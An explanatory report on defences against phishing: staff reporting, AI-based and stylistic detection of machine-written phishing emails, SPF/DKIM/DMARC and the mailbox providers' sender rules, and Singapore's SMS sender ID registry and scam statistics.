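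One option is to train people to report phishing emails. A single report can let the security team delete the same email from every inbox, while a low click rate protects only the people who didn't click. MM-ISAC, a security group for the mining and metals industry, published an argument that 1% of recipients reporting a phishing email does more good than a click rate below 10%. It recommends rewarding people who report and no longer shaming those who click.

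Reporting varied more than clicking did:

| Organisation | Clicked | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 7.2% | 16.8% |
| Financial technology firm | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| University, 2016 to 2020 | 12.5% | 5.6% |

Because the emails differed, these results can't be used to rank the staff. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting, because San Diego's employees could report an email in several ways. At the university, people who had reported one email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else, so most reports came from a fairly small group. An attacker who sends the same email to the whole organisation is likely to reach some of that group.

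At the financial technology firm, half of the reports arrived within 21 minutes. For 9 of the 17 emails that drew both clicks and reports, the first report came before the first click, typically by about 30 minutes. Rozema and Davis conclude that the security team would need automated tools to act on so short a warning. They also doubt that reports help much against spear phishing, because nobody else has received the same message.

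Neither training trial measured how people treated genuine mail, so a lower click rate could mean that people became more suspicious of all mail without getting better at spotting fakes. Suspicious employees may also report more genuine emails, which takes up the security team's time.

### Software that reads the message

Software can check every message without getting tired or distracted. Heiding and colleagues gave 381 emails to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote the automated emails in their click experiment. It detected phishing with 97.25% accuracy and raised no false alarms, whereas the Sydney students binned only 66% of phishing emails. Newer models would probably do better still.

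No whole number of emails out of 381 comes to 97.25%, so the figure probably describes only some of them, such as the phishing emails. The lack of false alarms is stronger evidence if more of the emails were genuine. If half were, a filter that wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine mail would still have a nearly 40% chance of raising no false alarms. In an inbox where 10 of every 1,000 messages are phishing, that filter would catch nearly all 10 and also flag about 5 genuine ones. The model may well do much better, but only a test with thousands of genuine emails could show it.

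Commercial filters can do much worse on unfamiliar messages, as did the one that flagged only 1 of the 3,949 Braunschweig emails. Many filters were trained on older phishing emails, which had spelling mistakes and repeated templates. Researchers have therefore tried training detectors to recognize the style of machine-written phishing. *Cross-model evaluation of phishing detectors against LLM-generated emails* (Gutierrez, Villegas-Ch and Govea, 2026) describes an earlier detector that distinguished 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o from genuine emails with 96% accuracy. The paper's own experiment tests what happens when the attacker uses a different model.

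The researchers collected 4,986 phishing emails written by GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.2 and Llama 3.3, and 5,000 written by people. They trained programs to tell the two apart using 17 features of style, such as polite phrases and variety of words. They scored the programs with F1, which combines how many of the machine-written emails a program finds with how often its "machine-written" label is right. A perfect score is 1. Programs scored 0.999 on emails from the model they were trained on, but the score fell by 28 percentage points on average on emails from a different model.

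The programs could still rank the emails well, so most of the loss came from the threshold, the cutoff for labeling an email machine-written. After the researchers reset it using a small sample from the new model, the gap shrank to 4 points. A program that had learned from all three models scored 0.997 on each. A company could therefore keep such a detector up to date fairly cheaply, if it knows that attackers have switched models and has some of their new emails to learn from.

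These scores don't measure how many frauds a filter would stop. Every email in the experiment was phishing, and the programs only judged who or what had written it. Use of a language model is a poor sign of fraud because honest people use them too. Of the 5,000 human emails, 3,000 came from collections named for 2007 and 2008, so the programs may partly have learned to tell old emails from new ones.

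Fraud tools now also rewrite messages that filters reject, so a filter trained on one version soon receives another. Some attackers never repeat a message. Proofpoint presented such a campaign in October, according to The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026). One attacker wrote to more than 30 estate agents at the same company from different accounts, asking each about a different property in different words. Every conversation ended with an invitation to a video meeting. In one, the link went to a real Google address, which passed reputation checks, and then redirected the agent to another site.

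An agent who reported one of these emails would not have helped a filter find the others by their wording. Proofpoint, which sells email security, argues that filters should look at what the sender wants the recipient to do. That would connect the 30 conversations, because they all led to the same request. But estate agents rely on enquiries from strangers, and a genuine buyer might also suggest a video call.

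## Proving the sending domain: the Gmail and Yahoo rules

The wording of an email and the request in it can't prove who sent it, but mail providers can check whether it comes from the domain shown in its address (the part after the @ sign). This check, called sender authentication, doesn't verify the rest of the address. Google and Yahoo began requiring large senders to authenticate their email in 2024, and Microsoft followed in 2025.

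### Why anyone can type any sender address

Mail servers pass messages to each other using SMTP, a protocol that dates from the 1980s. Each message has two sender addresses. The sending server gives the envelope address when it connects, and recipients rarely see it. The other address is in the message's From line, which mail programs display. The sender's software fills in both, and SMTP has no step for checking either. Herr and Levine (2026) describe the From address as "trivially forged throughout the history of email" in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current standard for one of the checks below.

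Hu and Wang (2018), in *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, sent forged messages to test accounts at 35 public email services, including Gmail, Yahoo Mail and iCloud. All but two delivered some of them to the inbox. Even services that ran every available check let forgeries through, because many owners of the forged domains had published weak instructions for handling them or none at all.

### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

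All three checks rely on the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory computers use to find the servers behind a domain name. Only someone who controls a domain can add entries for it, so a receiving server can treat those entries as statements from the domain's owner.

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) tests whether a server may send for a domain. The owner lists the permitted servers in DNS, and the receiver looks for the connecting server on that list. But the receiver uses the domain in the envelope address, which the reader doesn't see.
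- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature to the message. The sending server computes it from the text and some of the headers, including the From line. The receiver fetches the public key from the DNS entries of the domain named in the signature. A valid signature ties the unaltered message to that domain, which need not be the one in the From line, because a sender can sign for any domain they control.
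- **DMARC** connects these results to the address the reader sees. A message passes if it has passed SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the From line. One match is enough. Under the usual "relaxed" setting, news.example.com matches example.com, because both belong to the same organisation.

With DMARC, the owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail. "None" means the owner states no preference. "Quarantine" means the receiver should treat the messages as suspicious, usually by sending them to the spam folder, and "reject" means it should refuse them. The owner can also give an address for reports on who has been sending mail in the domain's name.

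### A forged address and a lookalike domain

Suppose a bank uses the domain mybank.example and has set up all three checks with a policy of "reject". A fraudster with a rented server first tries emailing the bank's customers with alerts@mybank.example in the From line.

1. For SPF, the fraudster has to choose an envelope address. If it also uses mybank.example, the rented server isn't on the bank's list and the check fails. If it uses a domain the fraudster owns, SPF passes, but for that domain.
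2. For DKIM, the fraudster doesn't have the bank's secret key. They can sign with their own key, and the signature will be valid, but again for their own domain.
3. For DMARC, the receiver looks for a pass that matches mybank.example and finds none. Following the bank's policy, it refuses the message.

Without DMARC, this message could have arrived with two valid passes and the bank's address on display.

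The fraudster then registers mybank-alerts.example, a lookalike domain (one chosen to resemble a real organisation's). As its owner, they can list the rented server in DNS, publish a public key and even set a policy of "reject".

| | Forged mybank.example | Lookalike mybank-alerts.example |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | Fails, or passes for another domain | Passes |
| DKIM | No valid signature from the bank | Passes |
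| Match with the From line | None | Full |
| DMARC result | Fail | Pass |
| What the receiver does | Refuses the message | Treats it as authenticated mail |

The checks prove which domain sent a message, not whether the domain's owner is honest. Herr and Levine state in the standard that a pass carries no judgement about the message or the domain's owner. A fraudster can pass about as easily as a bank can, so a pass doesn't distinguish honest senders from dishonest ones. But the fraudster can't easily pass as mybank.example itself, so the checks help only a reader, or a program, that knows the bank's real domain.

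DMARC does not cover lookalike domains or false display names. A display name is the text beside the address, and a fraudster can set it to "MyBank Security" while sending from any domain. Many phone apps show only the name until the reader taps it.

*PiMRef* (2025) describes a detector that works out whom an email claims to be from and checks whether the sending domain belongs to them. The detector would flag an email from mybank-alerts.example that claims to be from the bank. It can't detect an email that forges the bank's exact domain, because the domain then matches the claimed sender, so it relies on DMARC to block those emails first.

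### What the mailbox providers require

In October 2023, Google announced rules for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*). Yahoo backed the plan in the same announcement. From February 2024, these bulk senders had to authenticate their mail, offer a one-click way to unsubscribe from marketing, and keep spam complaints low.

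According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, bulk senders need both SPF and DKIM, and at least one of the two has to match the From line. They also need a DMARC record, but a policy of "none" is enough. A domain that reaches the threshold once counts as a bulk sender permanently. Google introduced enforcement gradually and tightened it in November 2025, and it may now refuse mail that fails authentication or send it to spam. The usual penalty for having no DMARC record is milder. Google won't help the sender with delivery problems, though it may also slow their mail.

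Microsoft's version took effect on 5 May 2025 and covers domains that send more than 5,000 emails a day to Outlook.com accounts. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* requires all three checks. Microsoft puts non-compliant mail in the junk folder, and the next step is to refuse it.

The rules leave two large gaps. They don't apply to the Google Workspace accounts that companies use, although business email compromise targets companies. They also don't cover smaller campaigns. The 3,310 machine-personalised emails in the Braunschweig experiment would have stayed below the threshold even if they had all gone to Gmail addresses on one day. Gmail has required some form of authentication from every sender since 2022, but a fraudster with their own domain can easily meet that requirement.

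### The companies' own results

Kumaran reports that unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 75% after the 2022 requirement. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* gives the figures Google released in October 2024 for that year's rules. Unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by 65%, 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages were sent in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders were following good security practice. If the 65% and the 265 billion describe the same mail, about 140 billion unauthenticated messages were still sent.

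These figures measure compliance, not fraud. The total of unauthenticated mail falls when a fraudster gives up, but it also falls when an honest newsletter sets up DKIM, or when a fraudster switches from forged addresses to a lookalike domain and sends just as much fraud. Neither Kumaran nor Valimail gives a figure for how much less fraud people received.

The rules may still have helped indirectly. A provider can't safely refuse unauthenticated mail while many honest senders fail the checks. Once honest senders pass, a failure is better evidence of fraud, and the provider can act on it.

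### How many domains refuse forgeries

Domain owners protect their names only if they choose "quarantine" or "reject", which specialists call enforcement. Four counts of popular domains show how many owners have chosen one of these.

Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, scanned 100,000 domains every day from April to December 2025. Berezin, in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, used a July 2026 snapshot of the top million domains. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* reports an August 2026 scan by his company, Palisade. The fourth count is EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026). Palisade and EasyDMARC both work in email authentication, so they have an interest in showing that much remains to be done.

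| Count | Domains | Publish DMARC | Enforce it, as a share of all domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Länge and colleagues, April 2025 | 100,000 | 55.6% | 26% |
| EasyDMARC, early 2026 | 1.8 million | 52.1% | 23% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | 1 million | 46% | 22% |
| Chenard, August 2026 | 99,300 | 58.1% | 37% |

Chenard's enforcement figure is higher partly because Länge and colleagues use a stricter definition. They count a domain as unprotected if its policy leaves out subdomains, since a fraudster could then send mail from an invented address such as john.doe@support.example.com. The scans also covered different lists of domains at different times. By any of these counts, most popular domains don't ask receivers to stop forgeries.

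The providers' rules seem to have led many owners to publish a record and then stop there. EasyDMARC found valid records on 29.1% of domains in 2023, before the rules, and on 52.1% in early 2026. But the most common record in Berezin's data, published word for word by 58,064 domains, contains only a policy of "none". It gives no address for reports, so the owner can't use it to prepare for a stricter policy. Over 30 days, the share of published records with an enforced policy fell by 0.44 percentage points. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone became less safe, because new records with a policy of "none" lower the share even if nobody weakens an existing policy.

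Länge and colleagues saw slow progress in 2025. Over eight months, the share of domains with a DMARC record rose from 55.6% to 58.4%, and the share with full rejection and reporting rose from 13.1% to 14.8%. About 89% of domains changed nothing. Some owners had made errors that invalidated their records, such as writing "quarantinei" for the policy.

Large organisations do better. Palisade's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026) found that 72.3% of the roughly 1,000 most popular domains publish DMARC and 83.4% of those enforce it, so about 60% of these domains are protected. Large senders also account for most mail. According to TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026*, which draws on data from the internet company Cloudflare, only 5.26% of the messages Cloudflare scanned came from domains with no DMARC policy, down from 6.54% a year earlier. Even so, a fraudster can choose to impersonate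 a domain that sends little mail, as long as the victim recognises its name.

### How much phishing now passes

The security company Darktrace detected 17.8 million phishing emails among its customers between December 2023 and July 2024, and 62% of them passed DMARC, according to BetaNews' *62 percent of phishing emails pass DMARC checks*. In 2025, 70% of more than 32 million phishing emails passed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Darktrace Flags 32 Million Phishing Emails in 2025 as Identity Attacks Intensify*. Cloudflare reports that 89% of unwanted messages passed authentication, but these probably include ordinary spam.

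Both companies sell filters that look beyond authentication, so they have a commercial interest in these figures. Darktrace may also not have seen forgeries that customers' mail servers had already refused, which would raise the share of the messages it did see that pass authentication. *PiMRef* found that only 10% of the emails in PhishPot, an open collection of phishing emails, forged the sender's address, while 90% relied on deceptive content. Here too, forgery may be rare partly because DMARC stops it.

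As with spelling errors, what a result means depends on how often genuine mail gets it too. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) has figures for company mail in January 2020, when 30.0% of clean emails and 10.4% of phishing emails passed DMARC. For recent mail, TechnologyChecker puts the pass rate at 89%, which is roughly the rate for genuine mail if most of the mail is genuine. Combining this with Darktrace's 70% for phishing, and assuming as before that 200 of every 1,000 messages are frauds, gives these results:

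| | Genuine mail that passes | Phishing that passes | Chance of fraud after a pass | Chance of fraud after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 30% | 10% | 8% | 24% |
| 2025 to 2026 | about 89% | 70% | 16% | 41% |

The two rows come from different companies' mail, so they are only a rough guide. In 2020, a failure meant little because most genuine mail failed too, while a pass was a fairly good sign. Now a failure is a much stronger warning, and a pass has lost most of its value. If phishing passed 89% of the time, the rate Cloudflare reports for unwanted mail, a pass would not help the recipient distinguish it from genuine mail.

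Of Darktrace's 32 million phishing emails, 1.6 million, or 5%, came from newly created domains. Even if all of those passed DMARC, they would make up only about 7% of the phishing emails that passed. The rest must have come from older domains, ordinary mail services and hacked accounts. Fraudsters may have registered some of the older domains long before using them.

### Hacked accounts and shared services

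A fraudster who takes over an employee's account at a real supplier sends mail through the supplier's own servers. SPF passes, the server adds the supplier's DKIM signature, and the domain matches. Darktrace describes a phishing campaign of this kind from familiar business senders, with unalarming subject lines such as "Proposal Document". The emails passed SPF, and some also passed DKIM and DMARC. Microsoft's filter scored all of them as not spam. *PiMRef*'s method would not help either, since the supplier named in the email does own the domain.

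Anyone can also open an account with a free mail service such as Gmail and send messages that pass all three checks as mail from gmail.com. The checks cover only the domain, not the name before the @ sign. A pass for a large company's domain shows that the message came through its systems, but the company itself has to stop one employee from writing as another.

Careless settings can also let an outsider pass. Herr and Levine note that many domain owners have published SPF lists covering large ranges of servers, and anyone who can send from a server in one of those ranges can pass as that domain. The group that revised DMARC discussed dropping SPF from it but could not agree.

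### Forwarding and mailing lists

Genuine mail can also fail the checks. Herr and Levine give the example of a bank customer who uses an address from their old university, which forwards mail to their real mailbox. The bank's message arrives from the university's server, which isn't on the bank's list, so SPF fails. DKIM usually still passes because forwarding doesn't change the text, and a message needs only one match. The standard therefore forbids domains with a "reject" policy from relying on SPF alone.

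Mailing lists often break both checks. A list sends the message from its own server, and many lists add a footer or put the list's name in the subject line, which invalidates the DKIM signature. If the author's domain has a policy of "reject", subscribers' providers may refuse the message. The list software may then treat those subscribers' addresses as invalid and remove them.

Most list software avoids this by changing the From line, so that a message from bob@example.com might appear to come from bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. The message then passes, but as mail from the list. Herr and Levine call such workarounds "far from ideal". The changed addresses also get subscribers used to seeing a colleague's name next to an unfamiliar domain, which is what display-name fraud looks like.

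For this reason, the standard advises against "reject" for domains whose users might post to mailing lists, so some of the policies of "none" in the counts above may be deliberate. It also tells receivers to weigh other evidence rather than refuse a message solely because of a "reject" policy. Herr and Levine add that few receivers follow this advice and that a new document is unlikely to change that.

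The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published this revision of DMARC in May 2026. IETF's *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (2026) is a Proposed Standard, while the 2015 version was only informational. The revision removes a setting that let domain owners apply their policy to only a percentage of failing mail. Länge and colleagues had advised against using it, because a fraudster could get around a 50% policy by sending more messages. Owners can now mark a policy as a test instead, and receivers then apply the next weaker policy.

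Forwarded mail still lacks a better solution. Under a scheme called ARC, a forwarding server records the results of its checks and signs that record, so the final receiver can see that a message passed before the forwarder altered it. The receiver still has to decide which forwarders to trust. Google requires ARC on forwarded mail and mailing-list messages, but Herr and Levine say no such method has come into wide use. IETF engineers are also working on DKIM2, a successor to DKIM. A server that altered a message would record its changes, so that a receiver could reverse them and check the original signature.

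### Logos and warnings

Readers don't see most of these checks, but providers have tried two ways of showing them the result. One is BIMI (Brand Indicators for Message Identification), which lets a domain's owner publish a logo for mail programs to display next to its messages. The domain first needs a DMARC policy of "quarantine" or "reject". Gmail also requires a certificate from a company that has checked the sender's right to the logo, so a fraudster can't display a bank's logo just by registering a lookalike domain.

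Few organisations use BIMI. Palisade found that of about 99,300 popular domains, 35,362 met the DMARC condition, but only 4,479 of those, or 4.5% of all the domains, had a BIMI record. A reader who distrusted any message without a logo would distrust nearly all their genuine mail. A logo is some evidence that the message came through the brand's own domain, but it would also appear on mail from a hacked account there. A fraudster can also paste the brand's logo into the body of a message, where an inattentive reader may mistake it for a BIMI logo.

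Mail programs can make forged messages look more trustworthy. In Hu and Wang's tests, 25 of the 35 services showed a contact's photo, name card or past emails beside a message forged to look as if it came from that contact. One service, Seznam.cz, marked a forged sender with a green tick and the words "trusted address".

The other way is to warn readers about messages that fail. Only 9 of the 35 services did this. Hu and Wang ran two experiments to test whether such warnings work. In the first, 425 people played an office worker and said how they would respond to screenshots of emails. A text warning that the service couldn't verify the sender lowered the click rate on all four phishing emails, by 12.3% to 37.9%. It also lowered clicks on a genuine email that carried the warning by mistake.

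In the second experiment, the researchers paid Yahoo Mail users for a survey that seemed to be finished. Ten days later, they sent the participants a phishing email that appeared to come from support staff at Amazon Mechanical Turk, the site used to recruit them. Half of the participants got a version with the warning.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Participants whose opens the researchers could track | 176 | 179 |
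| Opened the email | 94 | 86 |
| Clicked the link | 46 | 32 |
| Click rate among those who opened | 48.9% | 37.2% |

The warning may have cut clicks by about a quarter, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time if the warning had no effect. The true effect could plausibly range from 3 percentage points more clicks to 26 fewer. To detect such a difference reliably, each group would have needed roughly 280 people who opened the email, three times as many as it had. Hu and Wang suggest that the effect was smaller than in the role-play because the email caught people off guard. More than a third of those who opened the email with the warning still clicked.

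The position of the warning may matter too. Hu and Wang placed theirs in the body of the email, where most services that used warnings also put them. The sender controls the body, so a fraudster could add a banner there saying that the provider has verified the message. A message from a lookalike domain passes every check, so it wouldn't trigger the real warning.

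## Registered sender names: text messages in Singapore

DMARC ties an email to a domain, but a text message has no domain. The sender appears as either a phone number or a short name, called a sender ID, such as "OCBC". In December 2021, fraudsters in Singapore used that name to steal from customers of OCBC, one of the country's largest banks. In response, banks changed what their genuine messages contain, and the government restricted who may use a sender ID.

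### The fake OCBC texts

The texts told customers there was a problem with their account or card and linked to a copy of the bank's website, where victims typed in their login details. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Text Messages Targeting OCBC Bank Customers* (2021) reported at least 469 victims and losses of S$8.5 million (Singapore dollars) by 30 December. A later ministerial statement, reproduced in Finextra's *MAS to lay down further measures to strengthen response to phishing scams*, gave a total of 790 customers and S$13.7 million, an average of about S$17,300 each. They lost most of it between 23 and 30 December.

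Many of the fake texts appeared in the same thread as the bank's real ones, because phones group messages by sender name. The sender's software fills in that name, called the sender ID, much as it fills in an email's From line, so the fraudsters did not have to hack the bank or the phone. OCBC explained that phones can't distinguish a copied name from the real one. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for communications, said the name is "not automatically protected as part of the SMS protocol", the standard behind ordinary text messages, according to Milipol Asia-Pacific's *Authorities blocked more than 350 websites in OCBC phishing scam*.

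A customer who checked the sender would therefore have seen the right name, and scrolling up would have shown genuine messages from the bank. In the office role-play with the eye tracker, people who looked at the sender tended to fall for fewer phishing emails, but here the same habit gave false reassurance. Many people may not look at the sender. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025), a study of scam texts that phone users reported, cites research in which people relied on a text's content rather than its sender ID to spot fraud.

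### What a no-links rule adds

On 19 January 2022, the financial regulator and the banks' association announced that banks would remove clickable links from emails and texts to retail customers within two weeks (MAS and ABS, 2022). Two days later, DBS, another large bank, stopped sending non-essential texts (DBS, 2022).

Fraudsters can remove language cues by writing better, but banks control whether their own messages contain links. Under a no-links rule, once no bank sends them, a link in a message that claims to be from a bank is a sign of fraud. Customers can look for a link without having to judge tone or spelling. A fraudster who leaves out the link loses the easiest way to get a victim to a fake login page.

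The test weakens quickly if some genuine messages break the rule. Suppose customers receive 1,000 texts in a bank's name, of which 20 are frauds, and every fraud contains a link:

| Genuine texts that contain a link | All texts with a link | Chance that a text with a link is a fraud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100% |
| 1% | 30 | 67% |
| 5% | 69 | 29% |
| 20% | 216 | 9% |

Even if only one genuine text in twenty has a link, most texts with links are genuine, so a customer who rejects every text with a link will mostly reject genuine messages.

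OCBC did not follow such a rule before the fraud. According to its *Media Statement on anti-scam security measures* (2022), the bank had never put links in texts about banking transactions, but it did not remove them from its marketing emails and texts until 11 January 2022. Until then, customers had to know that a link was normal in an offer but suspicious in an account alert. Customers who received genuine offers with links also learned that links from OCBC could be safe.

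Genuine police messages could pass for fraud too. In 2025, the police and partner banks sent more than 32,800 texts to warn over 26,000 people who seemed to be paying scammers. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* estimates that this prevented S$267.5 million in losses, and reports that many victims learned they were being scammed only from the text. But a scammer might also send an unexpected text, claiming to be the police and mentioning the recipient's money. People who have learned to distrust such messages may ignore a real warning unless they can recognise the sender.

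The rule also has a gap that fraudsters already use. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* describes scammers who avoid filters by asking the recipient to call or text back. These messages contain no link, so a customer who takes the missing link as proof that the bank sent the message will be wrong. The January 2022 rule applied only to banks, so it didn't help people judge a link from a courier.

### How the registry works

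The no-links rule did not stop fraudsters from sending texts under another organisation's name. IMDA (2022), the regulator of Singapore's phone companies, had started a pilot registry of sender names in August 2021. As text fraud surged, it brought forward the full Singapore SMS Sender ID Registry and opened it in March 2022. An organisation registers the names it uses, and the companies that send bulk texts for others block any message that uses one of those names without permission.

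Joining was voluntary at first, and by August 2022 just over 120 organisations had done so. The registry protected only their names. A fraudster could still use the name of an organisation that hadn't joined, or make up a name that sounded like a bank's.

Fraudsters soon switched to other sender IDs. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Resurgence Of Bank Phishing Scams* (2022) describes fake bank texts in October 2022 from IDs such as "+1 (800) 11" and "+168730". Phones would not have grouped these with the bank's real messages. At least 26 people lost a total of S$37,000, or about S$1,400 each, far less than the OCBC victims lost. This is what one would expect if the registry had made the banks' names harder to copy, but there were few cases, and the banks had also tightened other controls since January.

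From 31 January 2023, every organisation that sends texts under a name had to register. Phones began showing "Likely-SCAM" in place of any unregistered name on the same date, according to IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023). Unlike a lookalike domain, which can pass DMARC, a made-up sender name now gets the warning label unless the registry accepts it. The protection therefore depends on the registry rejecting fraudsters who apply.

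The label on unregistered sender names was supposed to be temporary. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Relevance of ScamShield Mobile App*, organisations had six months to register before unregistered names would be blocked. But the government's Smart Nation page for the public, *SMS Sender ID Registry (SSIR)*, still describes labelling and does not mention blocking.

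Honest organisations that were slow to register had their texts labelled "Likely-SCAM", just as fraudsters did. IMDA's *Factsheet on Full SMS Sender ID Registry Regime* acknowledged that some organisations needed more time and that recipients could not clearly tell their texts from possible scams. The registry had 198 members in October 2022 and close to 4,000 by December 2023, so thousands of organisations joined late. Phones group texts by sender name, which had made the fake texts in the OCBC fraud look genuine. The same grouping would have put texts from a clinic or shop that missed the deadline in one "Likely-SCAM" thread with real scams, making them look more suspicious.

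If enough genuine texts carry the label, people may learn to ignore it. Smart Nation advises anyone unsure about a labelled text to ask family and friends, who may recognise a common scam but cannot check who sent the text.

Government agencies have since moved to a single name, "gov.sg". The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that agencies have sent 360 million texts under it, that 84% of the public recognise it, and that no scam text has ever come from it. A single name is easier to remember than dozens, and it works for the same reason as the no-links rule. If nearly all official texts come from "gov.sg", a text claiming to be from the tax office under any other name is suspect. Agencies use "gov.sg" for 98.5% of the purposes for which they send texts, so a few genuine exceptions may remain.

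### Who pays when the checks fail

OCBC made goodwill payments to the victims of the 2021 texts, but no rule obliged it to. Mothership's *S'pore banks & telcos may have to share losses of scams with victims* (October 2023) reported a proposal that firms that fail in their anti-scam duties should bear losses before consumers do. The resulting Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024 as a set of guidelines for banks, some payment companies and mobile operators.

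Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024) describes its method as a "waterfall". Suppose a customer loses S$10,000 after entering their details on a fake bank page:

1. If the bank failed in one of its duties, the bank is expected to pay the whole S$10,000.
2. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed in one of its own, the phone company pays.
3. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

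Whether a customer is repaid depends on whether the bank and phone company met their duties, because nobody splits the loss according to blame. After the public consultation, the regulators added a duty for banks to monitor accounts for fraud, according to Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (2024). A bank that fails to do this now risks having to cover losses from fraud it would have caught. A customer whose bank and phone company both followed the rules gets nothing under the framework, however convincing the fake was.

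IMDA's *Shared Responsibility Framework for Phishing Scams* (2023) covers only unauthorised transactions that result from phishing. Victims made the transfer themselves in 81.8% of the scams reported in 2025, so at most about 18% of cases could qualify. Phishing accounted for S$39.9 million, or 4.4%, of Singapore's scam losses that year. Britain's refund rules, by contrast, are aimed at transfers that victims make themselves.

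### What happened to scams by text

IMDA reported large falls in scams by text after each stage of the registry, but the early falls are hard to attribute to the registry. Mobile World Live (2022) gives IMDA's figure of a 64% drop between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. The last quarter of 2021 included the worst week of the OCBC fraud, so the number would probably have fallen anyway. The banks had also removed links from their texts by then, and phone companies began scanning texts for scams during 2022.

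Singapore's 64% fall happened under a voluntary registry, before the "Likely-SCAM" label was introduced in January 2023, so it is not evidence that labelling works. ISPreview, a British site that covers internet providers, wrongly writes that the fall came after Singapore adopted registration and merely marked messages with that label.

IMDA later reported a 70% fall in cases of scams by text in the three months after 31 January 2023. This is a better sign that compulsory registration helped, because the OCBC wave was long over by then and the rule had changed on a known date. But IMDA gives no case numbers with this figure, the phone companies' filters were still running, and three months is too short to show whether fraudsters found a way around the rule.

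Police figures show a further fall two years later. The 2024 numbers come from the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024*:

| How the scammer first made contact | Cases in 2024 | Cases in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text message (SMS) | 1,285 | 450 | −65% |
| Messaging app | 15,145 | 9,355 | −38% |
| Social media | 14,991 | 10,448 | −30% |
| Phone call | 6,739 | 5,477 | −19% |
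| Email | 792 | 934 | +18% |
| All scams, including other methods | 51,501 | 37,308 | −28% |

Text message scams fell more than any other kind in the table, but the registry was already compulsory throughout 2024, so it is unlikely to explain much of the change. MDDI (2026), the ministry for digital development, told parliament that the fall suggests newer anti-scam measures and tougher enforcement against the misuse of SIM cards have worked. A fraudster with a local SIM card can text from an ordinary phone number, which needs no registration.

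The registry can't explain the overall fall in scams either. Text messages started only 2.5% of the scams reported in 2024. These cases fell by 835 in 2025, about 6% of the total drop of 14,193. Total cases more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, from 23,933 to 51,501, while Singapore was building the registry and making it compulsory. Losses rose from S$632 million to S$1.11 billion over the same period, then fell to S$913 million in 2025.

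In the first half of 2026, cases continued to fall, down 14.4% from a year earlier to 16,821, and losses fell 17.9% to S$410.6 million. The fall in losses may shrink as the police update their figures. They first put losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million and later raised this to S$500.2 million. A similar increase for 2026 would bring losses to about S$450 million and cut the fall to about 10%.

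### Where the registry doesn't reach

In 2025, 14,832 scams began on messaging apps or phone calls, which the registry doesn't cover. That was 33 times as many as began by text message. These figures aren't enough to tell how many fraudsters would have sent fake bank texts if the registry had not existed. The police describe scammers moving from phone lines to online platforms, but cases on messaging apps also fell in 2025, and many of them are job or investment scams, which need a long conversation and were never likely to start with a text in a bank's name.

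Some phishing did move to social media advertisements. In 2025, the police recorded 2,670 cases in which victims followed a phishing link from one, often for a heavily discounted product. That is nearly six times the number of scams of every type that began with a text. Registered sender names don't protect people from advertisements that make no claim to come from their bank.

The same limit is clearer in scams where someone poses as a government official. These more than doubled in 2025, from 1,504 cases to 3,363, and victims lost S$242.9 million. Nobody sent a scam text from "gov.sg" in that time. The scammers mostly phoned or used WhatsApp, often posing as a bank employee before passing the victim to a supposed police officer.

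iMessages are harder to tell apart from ordinary texts, which the sender-name registry covers, because an iPhone shows both in the same app. iMessages travel through Apple's servers, so phone companies can't check the sender's name. Police describe fake courier notices sent as iMessages from random-looking email addresses or foreign numbers, with a link for paying a small redelivery fee. In November 2025 police directed Apple and Google to stop senders from faking "gov.sg" and the names of government agencies on their messaging services. A code of practice issued in August 2026 extended wider anti-scam duties to both services.

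British evidence suggests that the largest gap in a sender-name registry is texts from ordinary phone numbers. Agarwal and Vasek, who study scam texts, told the regulator Ofcom that these made up most of the texts in four months of public reports. They include the "Hi mum and dad" scam, in which a stranger poses as the victim's child with a new phone. An unfamiliar number fits that story, and the text carries no organisation's name for a registry to check.

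### Australia's register and American phone calls

Australia considered the same choice Singapore had faced. A document published by its Office of Impact Analysis (2024) compares no change, voluntary registration and compulsory registration. ISPreview lists Australia, Spain, Ireland, India and Singapore as the five countries that now require registration. ADMA's *Prepare now for the SMS sender ID Register* (2025), written for Australian marketers, gave November 2025 as the month registration would open.

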